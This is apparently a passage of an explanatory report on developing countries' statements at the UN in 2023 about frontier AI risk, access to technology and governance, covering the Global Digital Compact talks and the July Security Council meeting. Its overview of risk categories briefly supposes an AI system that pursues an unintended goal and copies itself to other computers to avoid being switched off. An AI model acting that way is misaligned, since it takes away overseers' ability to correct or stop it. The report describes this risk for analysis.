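# What developing countries said about frontier AI risk and access to AI at the United Nations in 2023, and what came of it

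## What was frontier AI, and where could developing countries discuss it in 2023?

In 2023 governments began to treat the most capable AI systems as a matter for diplomacy. The United Kingdom invited a small number of states, companies and researchers to the first summit on the safety of these systems, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. By then developing countries had been discussing AI at the United Nations for most of the year. They spoke about its dangers and their own lack of access to it, in forums that differed considerably in who could attend and what the discussions could lead to.

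### Frontier AI and its risks

"Frontier AI" was the British government's chosen term. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a public introduction to the summit, applied the term to general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition is relative, so a model that met it in 2023 would stop meeting it as better ones appeared. At the time it covered mainly large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text and pick up other abilities in the process. The government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. The definition left out narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, though the summit's scope included a few narrow systems with dangerous capabilities.

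Very few organisations had the money, skills, data and compute (the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run a model) to build a frontier model. The discussion paper put the cost of developing one in the tens of millions of pounds, and forecast that it would reach hundreds of millions or even billions. In the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), government scientists expected development to stay with a few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. All four are American or American-owned. China had a large AI industry of its own, but in nearly every other developing country, frontier AI came from foreign companies.

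Discussions of AI risk often sort it into misuse, accident and loss of control. Misuse is deliberate, as when a terrorist group gets a model's help in making a biological weapon. The discussion paper judged that the models of 2023 added only a little to this danger, expected later ones to add more, and noted that experts disagreed about how much. Accidents are unintended, and one of the paper's examples is a chatbot that recommends a toxic substance as a medicine. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A hypothetical example is a system that has a goal its developers never intended and copies itself to other computers so that nobody can switch it off. According to the paper, no system of 2023 could do that, and experts disputed whether any ever would.

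Any of these kinds of harm is a catastrophic risk if its scale is vast, and an existential risk if it threatens humanity's survival. The government scientists found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, but said many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely.

For the summit, the British government named two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. Accidents were not a third category, but the government's papers covered them under other descriptions. The scientists' list of future risks includes misapplication by a well-meaning user, poor performance at the intended task, and unexpected results when AI systems interact. The discussion paper also had a heading for "societal harms", which covered bias, lost jobs and a flood of unreliable information. The government did not deny that these mattered, but it held that other international processes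 and national policies were better places to deal with them. So a minister who complained at the UN about biased software was raising a problem that the summit's organisers had largely left to be handled elsewhere, even if a frontier model was the cause.

### Who counts as a developing country

There is no single agreed list of developing countries. The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by national income per person (low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high) and revises the groups every July. The first three groups are usually considered developing. This method is clear and applies to all countries alike, but it doesn't account for how countries see themselves or whom they negotiate with.

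Developing countries negotiate at the UN largely through the Group of 77 and China, or G77, a bloc that 77 states founded in 1964 and that now has 134 members. The group says its purpose is to promote its members' collective economic interests and strengthen their joint negotiating capacity. One member chairs the group each year and speaks for the rest, and in 2023 that was Cuba. The name mentions China separately because the Chinese government supports the group but does not consider itself part of it, although the group lists China as a member.

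Some G77 members are high-income countries. A comparison of the group's membership with *World Bank Country Classification by Income* (2024), the University of British Columbia's copy of the Bank's list, gives 19 high-income members out of 134, including Chile, Barbados, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Qatar and Uruguay. The World Bank moved Guyana to the high-income group in July 2023, after the country's oil and gas production more than doubled.

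G77 members have themselves argued over who belongs in the group. In 2010 Chile joined the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies, and kept its place in the G77. Nigeria and Tanzania objected, while Latin American members supported Chile. Global Issues' *Chile to Straddle Line Between Rich and Poor Nations* (2010) reported that the group's chair concluded that no rule covered dual membership and that members had no consensus on it.

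Conversely, some middle-income countries did not belong to the G77 in 2023, including Türkiye, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Russia. Mexico, also a middle-income country, had left the group after joining the OECD in 1994.

How much a statement shows about developing countries' views depends on who made it. When Cuba's ambassador spoke for the G77, the text was one that both Singapore and Chad could accept, so it is good evidence of common ground but rather poor evidence of what any single government wanted most. When the ambassador spoke for Cuba, the views were those of one state. Descriptions of developing countries' needs by the UN Secretary-General or a British minister may have been accurate, but they were not statements by developing countries.

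### Open rooms and closed ones

The UN General Assembly is open to all 193 member states, each with one vote. Its resolutions are not binding, but every September each government can address it on any subject. The talks on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that includes AI, were also open to all member states. They ran from January 2023 until the compact was adopted in September 2024. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had already adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.

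The Security Council has fifteen members and can make decisions that bind every state. Five are permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. In 2023, six of the ten were low- or middle-income countries (Albania, Brazil, Ecuador, Gabon, Ghana and Mozambique), and a seventh, the United Arab Emirates, was a high-income member of the G77. Developing countries as a group were therefore well represented, but well over a hundred of them had no seat.

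Developing countries had less access to the main forums outside the UN. The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had no developing country among its members. The OECD had 38 members in 2023, of which four (Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Türkiye) were middle-income. The Global Partnership on AI, which promotes the OECD's AI principles, had 29 partners, most of them rich, though Brazil, India and Senegal had joined. Under India's chairmanship, its members later adopted a declaration in New Delhi that sought a more diverse membership "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries", as quoted in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Developing countries had a larger role in the G20, which India chaired in 2023. Its members included Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but no small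 or very poor state.

The UK government listed the OECD, the Global Partnership, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI process as places where work was already under way on AI harms outside the summit's main focus, such as bias and lost jobs. Most developing countries belonged to none of them. The UK may not have intended this, but a government in, say, Malawi that worried about those harms would have been outside the bodies that the UK recommended for discussing them.

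In October 2023, the Secretary-General appointed a group of experts, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), counted which states had endorsed each of seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. The seven G7 countries were parties to all of them, and 118 countries were parties to none.

| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives | Countries in the group |
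|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |

The figure of 118 comes from a sample of seven initiatives: the OECD and G20 principles on AI (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024), a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership (2022), a G7 ministers' statement (2023), and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits (2023 and 2024). The last two did not exist when developing countries were making their case in mid-2023, so at least 118 states were outside all the others at that time. The count treats a state as included if it endorsed even one text, such as the G20 principles, whether or not it had any say in the drafting. The advisory body, which went on to recommend new UN institutions, also left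 out the UN's own agreements, including UNESCO's, in which nearly all states take part. The count therefore shows a real gap in participation, but only in the bodies that rich countries had set up among themselves.

### The year in outline

| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | UN member states begin talks on the Global Digital Compact |
| 19–21 May | G7 leaders meet in Japan and launch the Hiroshima AI process |
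| 7 June | The UK announces that it will host a summit on AI safety |
| 18 July | The Security Council holds its first meeting on AI |
| Early September | The UK publishes its aims for the summit and opens formal talks with other countries |
| 15–16 September | G77 leaders meet in Havana on science, technology and innovation |
| 19–26 September | Governments address the General Assembly in its annual debate |
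| 25 October | The UK publishes its discussion paper on frontier AI |
| 26 October | The Secretary-General announces the members of the advisory body on AI |
| 30 October | G7 leaders issue guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers |
| 1–2 November | The Bletchley Park summit meets; on its first day 28 countries and the European Union agree the Bletchley Declaration |

Most of the UN statements came before the British papers that explained what frontier AI was, so a diplomat who spoke in July had little reason to use the word "frontier". Its absence from a speech is therefore weak evidence that the speaker did not care about the most capable systems. The risks the speaker described are a better guide. A warning about a machine escaping human control, for example, concerns a frontier risk whether or not it uses the term.

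### How to tell whether anyone listened

When a declaration includes something a state had asked for, the state's request may be the reason, or the declaration might have included it anyway. Four tests help to tell which, and they apply to every claim that developing countries influenced a summit or a UN institution.

One test is whether the request came before the text, and preferably before its first draft. In early September the UK published its aims for the summit, which included showing how safe development would let AI "be used for good globally". Speeches at the General Assembly two weeks later cannot be the origin of that aim, even if they closely resemble what the summit later said about it, but they could have given it more weight.

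Matching wording is also evidence of influence, especially when the wording is unusual. UN documents had used the term "digital divide", meaning the gap in connectivity, equipment and skills between and within countries, for about twenty years before 2023, so finding it in both an African minister's speech and a summit declaration proves almost nothing. If a government proposed a particular fund or panel with a stated task, and the same thing later appeared under a similar name, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

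People who took part can also describe things that no published text records, such as who insisted on a paragraph and who gave way. But they have reasons to slant their accounts, since hosts want to be seen as having listened and delegates as having got what they wanted. Their accounts are most convincing when they go against the speaker's own interest, or when people from opposing sides give the same one.

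The last test, which I suspect is the one most often skipped, is to look for other explanations. The host may have planned the measure from the start, or another rich government or a company may have wanted it. Two texts may resemble each other because both borrowed from a third, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation. A host that hopes for many signatures may add a paragraph on development without being asked. If such an explanation fits the record as well as influence does, influence remains possible but unproven.

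## What did developing countries ask for in the Global Digital Compact talks?

The talks on the Global Digital Compact gave developing countries an early chance to tell every other government what they wanted from AI. Nobody had drafted the text yet, so a request made in spring 2023 could still have shaped it. The G77 asked for access to technology, and at least one of its members, Bangladesh, also warned of danger.

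### How the talks worked

In October 2022 the president of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors, Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Claver Gatete of Rwanda, as co-facilitators of the talks. Co-facilitators chair the meetings, look for points on which governments might agree, and later write the drafts. In their first letter to governments, Eneström and Gatete (2023) listed seven issues from an earlier report by the Secretary-General, including "Promote regulation of artificial intelligence". AI was on the agenda before any developing country had spoken, so its inclusion is not evidence of their influence.

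The talks began with a general meeting on 30 January 2023, followed by two meetings in February with companies, academics and campaigners. Eight themed sessions, or "deep dives", took place between March and June. Eneström and Gatete wrote on 22 February that these sessions were meant to inform, share knowledge and allow questions, so nobody was negotiating wording. The United Nations' *Roadmap for the intergovernmental process on the Global Digital Compact* (2023) gave each session its own day, with AI on 2 June. In the final schedule, on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page, the AI session was on the morning of 25 May and a session on digital trust and security was that afternoon.

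That kind of timetable is hard on a small embassy, as the G77 had pointed out at the first meeting. In *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, Cuba's ambassador, Pedroso Cuesta (2023), told the co-facilitators that small delegations could not staff a long series of whole-day sessions, and asked them to let officials in national capitals take part remotely. Eneström and Gatete partly met this request in their invitation of 19 May 2023. Officials elsewhere could watch online, but a government could speak only through a delegate in the room in New York, while companies and campaign groups could speak remotely.

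Each speaker had three minutes. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, and a representative of Microsoft introduced the subject. The co-facilitators asked three questions: how to turn principles for AI into practical measures, what would make AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's 17 development aims for 2030), and how regulators and innovators could work together "while protecting human and planetary safety, human agency, and fundamental rights". The third question gave delegations an opportunity to discuss dangerous AI.

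### The Group of 77's demands

Guevara Rodríguez (2023), a third secretary at Cuba's mission, presented the G77's position in *Statement of the Group of 77 and China*. He began by saying that governments recovering from the pandemic had to choose between reviving their economies and paying for schools and hospitals. New technologies added to the pressure because developing countries needed them but lacked equal access. He cited a UN estimate that AI might contribute $13 trillion to $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and said developing countries would need stronger digital infrastructure, particularly fast internet connections, to benefit.

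The group wanted international cooperation to bring accumulated knowledge about developing and using new technologies to developing countries, so that all could benefit "on an equal footing". Guevara Rodríguez did not say who should share this knowledge or how. The demand could mean anything from holding a series of workshops to sharing knowledge of how to train a frontier model, much of which companies treat as a trade secret.

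He said that the Compact could "explore the possibility" of norms, principles and regulatory standards for AI, with developing countries taking an effective part. These norms would concern the use of AI for sustainable development, and he did not mention how companies should build or test their models. The demand was mostly about who would write the rules, and other governments could meet it easily by giving developing countries a role in writing them and training their representatives.

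The training came under capacity-building. The group wanted governments to give capacity-building "due consideration" when they carried out two 2015 agreements, the 2030 Agenda and the Addis Ababa Action Agenda on financing development. The group did not ask for a new AI fund or a specific sum.

The most far-reaching demands concerned access. Developing countries wanted the Compact to "consider and evaluate the need for" a stronger international technology framework. This framework could offer them preferential access to relevant advanced technologies, develop their productive capacities, end "discriminatory restrictions" and promote research relevant to the development goals. Preferential access means better terms than other buyers get, as when a rich country charges lower tariffs on goods from poor ones. That goes beyond an equal footing, but is compatible with it if the preference is meant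 to make up for an unequal start.

Guevara Rodríguez did not say which restrictions he meant, but the group's other statements suggest that they may have included sanctions. In January Pedroso Cuesta had called on states to refrain from "unilateral economic, financial or trade measures". On the afternoon of 25 May another Cuban diplomat, De Armas García (2023), said in *Statement on behalf of Group of 77 and China* that unilateral coercive measures made it harder for developing countries to connect to the internet. "Unilateral coercive measures" is the usual UN phrase for sanctions that a state imposes without Security Council approval, and Cuba has been under American ones since the 1960s. "Discriminatory restrictions" could also include American export controls on advanced chips, but nothing in the AI statement shows that the group had them in mind.

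The bloc called action on the digital divide "imperative", but it proposed exploring or evaluating AI norms and preferential access. Blocs often use such softer wording in joint statements, and it makes a demand easier to drop later.

The group did not mention catastrophic risk, loss of control, biased systems, lost jobs or criminal use of AI. The one danger it named was a wider digital divide. (The statement does refer to "frontier technologies", but at the UN that phrase covers new technologies in general, not frontier AI in particular.) The statement left out so much partly because the group divided its subjects between sessions, and De Armas García spoke about disinformation and cybercrime that same afternoon. Many members may also have had no settled position on AI risk in May 2023, which would have left the group with nothing to agree on. Still, the co-facilitators had asked about safety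 directly, and the group chose to spend its time on access.

The AI statement continued what the group had been saying all year. In March, Cuba's first deputy foreign minister, Peñalver Portal (2023), in *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, told the session on connectivity that the Compact must address the structural obstacles developing countries faced in "accessing new and emerging technologies". He listed technological monopoly among the causes of the digital divide and asked for technology transfer. The AI statement does not use the terms technological monopoly or technology transfer, so on these points the group was a little milder about AI than about digital technology as a whole.

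### Bangladesh's warning and Singapore's tools

Bangladesh, a lower-middle-income country, aligned itself with the G77 but went well beyond the group's position. Its UN mission told the same session that AI held immense promise but also "profound risks to society and humanity", and that governments should proceed with "extreme caution". It asked for comprehensive frameworks covering technical standards, ethics, accountability and data governance.

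Bangladesh also proposed a global, non-profit International Agency for AI, with guidance and support from governments, large technology companies, non-profits, universities and society at large. The agency would bring these groups together to write frameworks, policies and guidelines for the development and oversight of AI. Bangladesh did not propose that it inspect laboratories, license models or punish anyone, so it would have only a limited resemblance to the International Atomic Energy Agency, despite the similar name. Giving companies a role was also in some tension with the G77's insistence in January that member states continue to drive the Compact process.

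Much of the language in Bangladesh's statement came from elsewhere. In March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had used the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" and called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In April, Marcus and the researcher Anka Reuel had argued in *The Economist* for a global, non-profit International Agency for AI, backed by the same groups that Bangladesh listed. Marcus was one of the two people who introduced the session. The statement also repeats the co-facilitators' question about human and planetary safety almost word for word.

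Although Bangladesh borrowed the wording, its concern may have been real, since it chose to give a warning that its bloc had left out. But it did not say what the profound risks were, and it did not mention loss of control or weapons. If a summit or a UN body later took up the idea of an international agency, the article in *The Economist* would be at least as likely a source as Bangladesh's three-minute speech.

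Singapore, one of the high-income members of the G77, also took a different approach. In *Intervention by First Secretary Matthew Wong of Singapore*, Wong (2023) made three proposals and illustrated each with something Singapore had already built. He said the Compact should steer more effort towards AI for public benefit, since most of the money was going into commercial uses, and gave the example of a system that detects three major eye conditions. He also wanted UN agencies to work with interested states on free tools for testing AI systems, and offered A.I. Verify, a Singaporean toolkit that organisations can use to check their own systems against international principles. Finally, he called on governments to invest in secure ways to exchange data across borders, because he considered access to data critical to making AI accessible to all, "particularly small States and developing countries".

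The access Wong sought was mainly to data, and he did not ask for preferential terms or an end to restrictions. He treated risk as something companies could manage with voluntary tests. Singapore's proposals suited a country with products and experience to offer.

Pakistan's emphasis was closer to the group's. In a different UN discussion in late March, its UN mission suggested using the Compact talks to ensure access to emerging technologies for all nations, "especially for developing countries". By contrast, Denmark opened its remarks on 25 May by calling ambitious regulation "paramount", according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global Digital Compact deep dive on AI and emerging technologies*. The UN does not produce official written records of informal consultations, so the surviving texts are largely those that missions published themselves. Other developing countries may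 have raised the same fears as Bangladesh without publishing their statements.

Civil society groups from developing countries also took part in the themed sessions, though they did not speak for their governments. One was Data Privacy Brazil (2023), which belonged to an alliance of organisations from Bolivia, Brazil, India, Kenya and other African countries.

### The Secretary-General's proposals

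The strongest warning about AI in the talks' official documents came from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. In the United Nations policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (May 2023), he wrote that companies were racing to sell AI before anyone had properly assessed the consequences, and that it was harder to bring a soft toy to market than an AI chatbot. He worried about surveillance, disinformation and weapons without human control, and called the potential for "global harms that we cannot mitigate" alarming.

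Guterres wanted AI to be safe and "under accountable human control". He proposed that governments and industry urgently begin joint research to make AI systems safe, interpretable and aligned with human values. He asked governments to consider requiring that a minimum share of AI investment go to governance and alignment. He also asked them to consider a fund for research and preparedness on existential risks from AI, an idea he took from an earlier panel of advisers. Finally, he proposed that they set up a high-level advisory body on AI, with experts from governments, UN agencies, industry, universities and civil society, to study existing rules and recommend options.

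In the brief, Guterres also suggested several ways to support development, including pooling data, AI expertise and infrastructure across borders, setting aside an agreed percentage of development aid for digital projects, and training a million "digital champions", a quarter of them in Africa. He did not propose preferential access to advanced technology or an end to restrictions on its sale.

Secretary-General Guterres and his advisers brought the idea of existential risk into the Compact talks. The G77 had been wary of his proposals. Pedroso Cuesta said in January that taking part in the talks did not mean accepting the other processes in Guterres's wider programme. That October, Guterres appointed an advisory body, as he had proposed publicly in May. Bangladesh had suggested a similar idea, an agency, also in May, but Guterres did not need to borrow it.

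### Cape Town and the July resolution

African officials and experts met in Cape Town on 4 and 5 July to prepare a contribution to the Compact. According to the UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Draft policy declaration on the African contribution to the global digital compact* (2023), they came from 32 of the commission's members and represented government, business, civil society and academia. The list of participants has about 60 names from 26 African countries. More than a third were from South Africa, and none were from Nigeria or Egypt. Most of the government participants were advisers, engineers and middle-ranking officials from communications ministries, and four were members of parliament. The draft declaration is therefore good evidence of what specialists thought, but it did not commit any government.

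These specialists said much more than the G77 about the risks of AI. They wanted rules on transparency, liability and redress when an AI system makes a decision about someone. They listed biased data, discrimination, the identification of individuals from supposedly anonymous data, and breaches of copyright. They also recommended safeguards against malicious use of generative AI and checks that such systems "function as intended". These concerns cover some misuse and accidents on an everyday scale, but the specialists did not mention loss of control or catastrophe. The draft says that the safety and security of complex AI systems must be addressed because failures would damage trust in AI as a tool for development.

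The drafters saw a sign of opportunity in Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI and Google's $300 million stake in Anthropic, both frontier AI developers, but asked whether Africa had the infrastructure to benefit. Only 40 per cent of Africans were using the internet in 2022, compared with 66 per cent of people worldwide.

The AI chapters mostly recommend measures for African regulators, such as codes of conduct, rules based on risk, and regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can try out a new product under supervision without meeting every rule. Elsewhere, the document asks the outside world for technology transfer for infrastructure and skills, a larger African role in global negotiations, and the ability to tax global platforms that have no offices in the countries where they earn money. It also acknowledges that many African governments lacked the "resources, expertise or political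 will" to invest heavily in digital infrastructure.

On 25 July 2023, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 77/320, *Impact of rapid technological change*, which is about how new technology affects progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals. Only one of its operative paragraphs names AI, and the resolution does not mention AI's risks. In that paragraph, governments encouraged the use of digital public goods, which "may include" open-source software, open data and "open artificial intelligence models". Developers of an open model publish its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt it. This gives real access to countries that cannot afford to train a model, although they still have to pay for hardware. The resolution also reaffirms the value of technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", a standard UN phrase that allows the owner of a technology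 to refuse.

The resolution passed by consensus. The title of the United Nations' *Legality of Acts against Religious Symbols, Books Ignites Contentious Debate* suggests that delegates were preoccupied with other matters that day. The UN General Assembly was more divided on the successor resolution, 79/334, which it adopted in September 2025 by 157 votes to 2, with one abstention.

### What the co-facilitators kept

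On 1 September Eneström and Gatete sent governments a three-page letter assessing the consultations, the United Nations (2023) issues paper. It was the first official summary of what they had heard, and it came before any draft of the Compact.

| Request by developing countries | Treatment in the issues paper |
|---|---|
| Close the digital divide (G77) | Prominent, with a call to connect the 2.7 billion people still offline |
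| Build capacity (G77) | Included for digital skills in general, with no link to AI |
| Share knowledge of new technologies (G77) | Reduced to an exchange of best practices on digitalisation |
| Write AI norms with developing countries taking part (G77) | Standards appear as a possible response to risk; nothing on who writes them |
| Preferential access to advanced technologies (G77) | Absent |
| End discriminatory restrictions (G77) | Absent |
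| An International Agency for AI (Bangladesh) | Absent |
| Access to data for small and developing states (Singapore) | Data flows across borders appear, without mention of these states |

In the paper's only paragraph on AI, the co-facilitators acknowledged AI's benefits for productivity and development and saw a need for a "common understanding of the risks entailed". They noted that speakers had mentioned regulation, standards and guardrails as ways to deal with some of those risks, and had stressed "transparent and equitable risk-based approaches". They didn't say what the risks were or who had raised them, and they didn't mention Guterres's advisory body or his suggested fund for existential risks.

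The requests that stayed in the co-facilitators' paper were mainly ones nobody opposed. The co-facilitators said they were identifying points with wide support, and a paper written to do that will tend to leave out more contentious requests. Preferential access would have required concessions from rich countries and their companies, and an end to restrictions would have involved sanctions policy. The requests that stayed are weak evidence that developing countries influenced the paper, because connecting everyone to the internet was already on the co-facilitators' list in January, before the consultations began.

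The African contribution could have had only a limited effect on the paper, because the Economic Commission for Africa printed it in October, a month too late. However, an official from the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy had been in Cape Town and could have passed on the main points. Also in October, Zambia's ambassador replaced Rwanda's as co-facilitator. Governments did not begin negotiating the Compact's text until 2024.

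The British government published the aims of its summit within days of the September paper. A British official who relied on that paper for opinion at the UN would have read a lot about connectivity but almost nothing about the demand for access to advanced technology, and would not have known that a developing country had warned of profound risks to humanity.

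## What did developing countries say about AI risk in the Security Council in July 2023?

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. Britain held the presidency and chose the subject. Albania, Brazil, Ecuador, Gabon, Ghana and Mozambique were the six developing countries that spoke as elected members. All but Albania belonged to the G77, which two months earlier had named only one danger from AI, a wider digital divide. Speaking for themselves, and on an agenda about peace and security, the six governments said much more about the dangers. Two raised the possibility of people losing control of AI.

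The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), is the safest guide to who said what, because shorter accounts contain errors. According to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, a press summary, Mozambique's minister noted "credible evidence" that AI posed a real risk. He had in fact talked about what governments should do if such evidence emerged. Diplo Foundation's *UNSC meeting*, a summary by an AI system, attributes part of Brazil's speech to the United States and France, and credits Gabon with a point about unequal resources that Mozambique had made. (Diplo does warn readers to check its text against the official record.)

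### What the Council heard first

Three briefers spoke before any government. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) said that the creators of generative AI had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He feared its use by terrorists, criminals and states, and its combination with nuclear weapons and biotechnology. He wanted a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

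Guterres welcomed calls from "some Member States" for a new UN body on AI. He didn't name them, but Bangladesh, which had proposed an agency in May, may have been one. He suggested three existing bodies as inspiration: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. Because these bodies do such different jobs, a government could support his idea without committing itself to inspections.

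Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described two sources of danger. One was misuse, since a system that helps people understand biology might also help them make a biological weapon. The other was unpredictability, because companies were building systems they did not understand, like engines built without knowing the science of combustion. Clark said nobody had standards for testing "frontier systems", and he was the only speaker that morning to use the word "frontier". He wanted governments to invest in their own tests, because without them officials knew far less about AI than the companies they were supposed to regulate.

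Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said he was giving his personal view, gave the strongest warning. He told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. He said that AI might exploit human weaknesses without understanding life and death, and that people had not given a future superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. He said finding a solution could take decades, and suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI.

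James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, then said that the UK would host a summit on AI safety in the autumn. He promised to involve "the widest coalition of international actors". None of the six developing countries mentioned the summit in their speeches.

### Mozambique and Ecuador on losing control

Manuel Gonçalves, deputy foreign minister of Mozambique, one of the poorest countries in the world, told the Council that AI's rapid progress had raised concerns that it "may no longer be safely controllable", and that caution was warranted. He said some models had shown capabilities beyond their creators' understanding and control, with the potential for "catastrophic outcomes". To illustrate the danger, he recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who in Goethe's poem enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't make it stop.

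Gonçalves exaggerated when he described AI models as "self-programming machines" in a continuous loop of self-improvement. In 2023 engineers still designed and trained each new model, and a finished model did not rewrite itself. His warnings about other harms, such as scams, misinformation, cheating by students and the recruitment of terrorists, were better supported.

Gonçalves's main proposal was that governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor the use of AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. This condition makes the proposal easier for a sceptic to accept, but he did not say who would judge the evidence or how much would be enough. Treaties also take years to negotiate, so if governments wait for the evidence before starting, the treaty could come too late.

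Gonçalves also connected risk with access, which none of the other five did in any detail. He wanted a global digital pact through which advanced countries would share technological knowledge with countries in the early stages of AI development, partly to reduce misuse. He said that countries have very unequal supplies of data, computing power, electricity and skills, and warned that AI could cause conflict if it made such inequalities worse. In May the G77 had asked for shared knowledge so that all countries could benefit from AI, and Gonçalves gave rich countries a reason to share it for their own security.

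Ecuador's representative, Pérez Loose, was the only government speaker to mention the alignment problem. Researchers usually use this term for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. He described it less precisely, as the question of how to ensure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us", and said Einstein, Oppenheimer and von Neumann had asked themselves the same thing. Those scientists worried about what people would do with a discovery, so the comparison fits misuse better than a system that nobody can stop. Still, he treated the destruction of humanity as a serious subject for the Council.

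Pérez Loose spent longer on weapons. He said Ecuador rejected the militarisation of AI, wanted human decision-making and control over every weapon system, and favoured banning autonomous weapons that humans could not sufficiently control. He also shared Guterres's alarm about a link between AI and nuclear weapons.

He considered ethical principles indispensable but not enough, and saw a legally binding international framework as the answer. It is not clear what the framework would cover. He introduced it as the way to benefit from AI without adding to its threats, which suggests a general treaty, but the sentences before and after are about autonomous weapons. He raised access only briefly, when he agreed on the need to bridge the digital divide and form partnerships for the peaceful use of existing technologies.

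### Brazil and Ghana on weapons

Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, read out an opening paragraph on AI's risks and opportunities, then said that ChatGPT had written it. He said the paragraph contained "conceptual imprecisions" but showed how sophisticated such tools had become. He added that even Brazil's best researchers could not yet assess the full scale of what was coming.

Brazil's representative then gave "a very stern warning" about AI and weapons of mass destruction. He said Brazil was alarmed by news that AI-assisted systems could develop new poisonous compounds within hours and design new pathogens. He also said governments should not allow the possibility of a link between nuclear weapons and AI. The chemical and biological risks he described are risks of misuse, which the British government later made one of the two themes of its summit.

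França Danese wanted governments to move quickly towards strong norms on autonomous weapons, based on "meaningful human control". He cited a principle that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons, had approved in 2019. Under that principle, people must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine. He had warned most sternly about AI-designed poisons and pathogens, but he proposed no new rule or institution to deal with them.

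Ghana's ambassador, Harold Agyeman, called autonomous weapons "a foremost source of concern". He accepted that states might develop them to reduce casualties, but thought that rivals would respond with their own, as they had with nuclear arms. He also said the world could not risk weapons beyond human control. More generally, he wanted governments to avoid repeating the experience of earlier technologies that could "unleash disaster of global proportions". This comes close to a warning of catastrophe, but his concern was military rivalry, and he did not suggest that AI might act against human wishes.

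Agyeman also warned that terrorist groups in Africa might be experimenting with AI technologies, including drones, and said governments should anticipate the consequences. He wanted companies and universities, which were doing much of the development, to join the discussion and help prevent their work from being diverted. His other proposals were principles and frameworks for peaceful use, and voluntary arrangements under which states would tell one another about their AI-enabled systems and policies. Such notifications can prevent an accidental war, but they don't restrict what states build.

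The text that Ghana's mission published in *Artificial Intelligence* (Agyeman, 2023) is almost identical to the speech in the official record, so Ghana had evidently settled its position beforehand rather than in reaction to Zeng or Clark. Agyeman was also enthusiastic about AI for peacekeeping, sometimes on weak evidence. He said an AI system for gauging Libyan opinion had helped the peace there, and cited Libya's better position in the 2022 Global Peace Index, but a country's position can improve for many other reasons.

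### Gabon, Albania and the six compared

Gabon's representative, Ngyema Ndong, spent much of her speech on AI's benefits for peacekeeping, such as early warning, mine detection and delivering aid. But she argued that these benefits would disappear when foreign troops left unless local communities had made the technology their own. She wanted states, organisations and local people to learn how AI systems are made and distributed, which went beyond giving them access to a finished product.

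Ngyema Ndong, speaking for Gabon, warned of cyberattacks, disinformation, data theft and the use of AI by terrorists and criminals. Gabon wanted the UN to help develop a regulatory framework with "appropriate control mechanisms" and to act as guarantor of international governance. Ngyema Ndong did not say what these mechanisms would control or whether they would bind companies. She said that AI without reliable rules could pose a genuine threat to international peace, but she did not mention catastrophe or loss of control.

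Albania, a member of NATO, was closer to the Western members of the Council. Its ambassador, Ferit Hoxha, said that some people, "more alarmist" than others, had warned of a risk to civilisation. He still thought it right to ask serious questions about a technology whose designers often could not explain its outputs. He said the world was ill prepared for the threats of disinformation, cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and advanced biological weapons. Albania wanted governments to use and update existing rules, and to add safeguards and clear lines of responsibility nationally and internationally.

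| Country | Catastrophic risk | Instrument wanted | Forum preferred | Access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | Named, including loss of control | Treaty if credible evidence of existential risk emerges; privacy rules; pact to share knowledge | Talks between governments; no body named | Raised at length |
| Ecuador | Named, through alignment and nuclear weapons | Legally binding framework; ban on autonomous weapons without sufficient human control | No body named | Raised briefly |
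| Brazil | Named, through weapons of mass destruction | Norms on autonomous weapons | General Assembly | Not raised |
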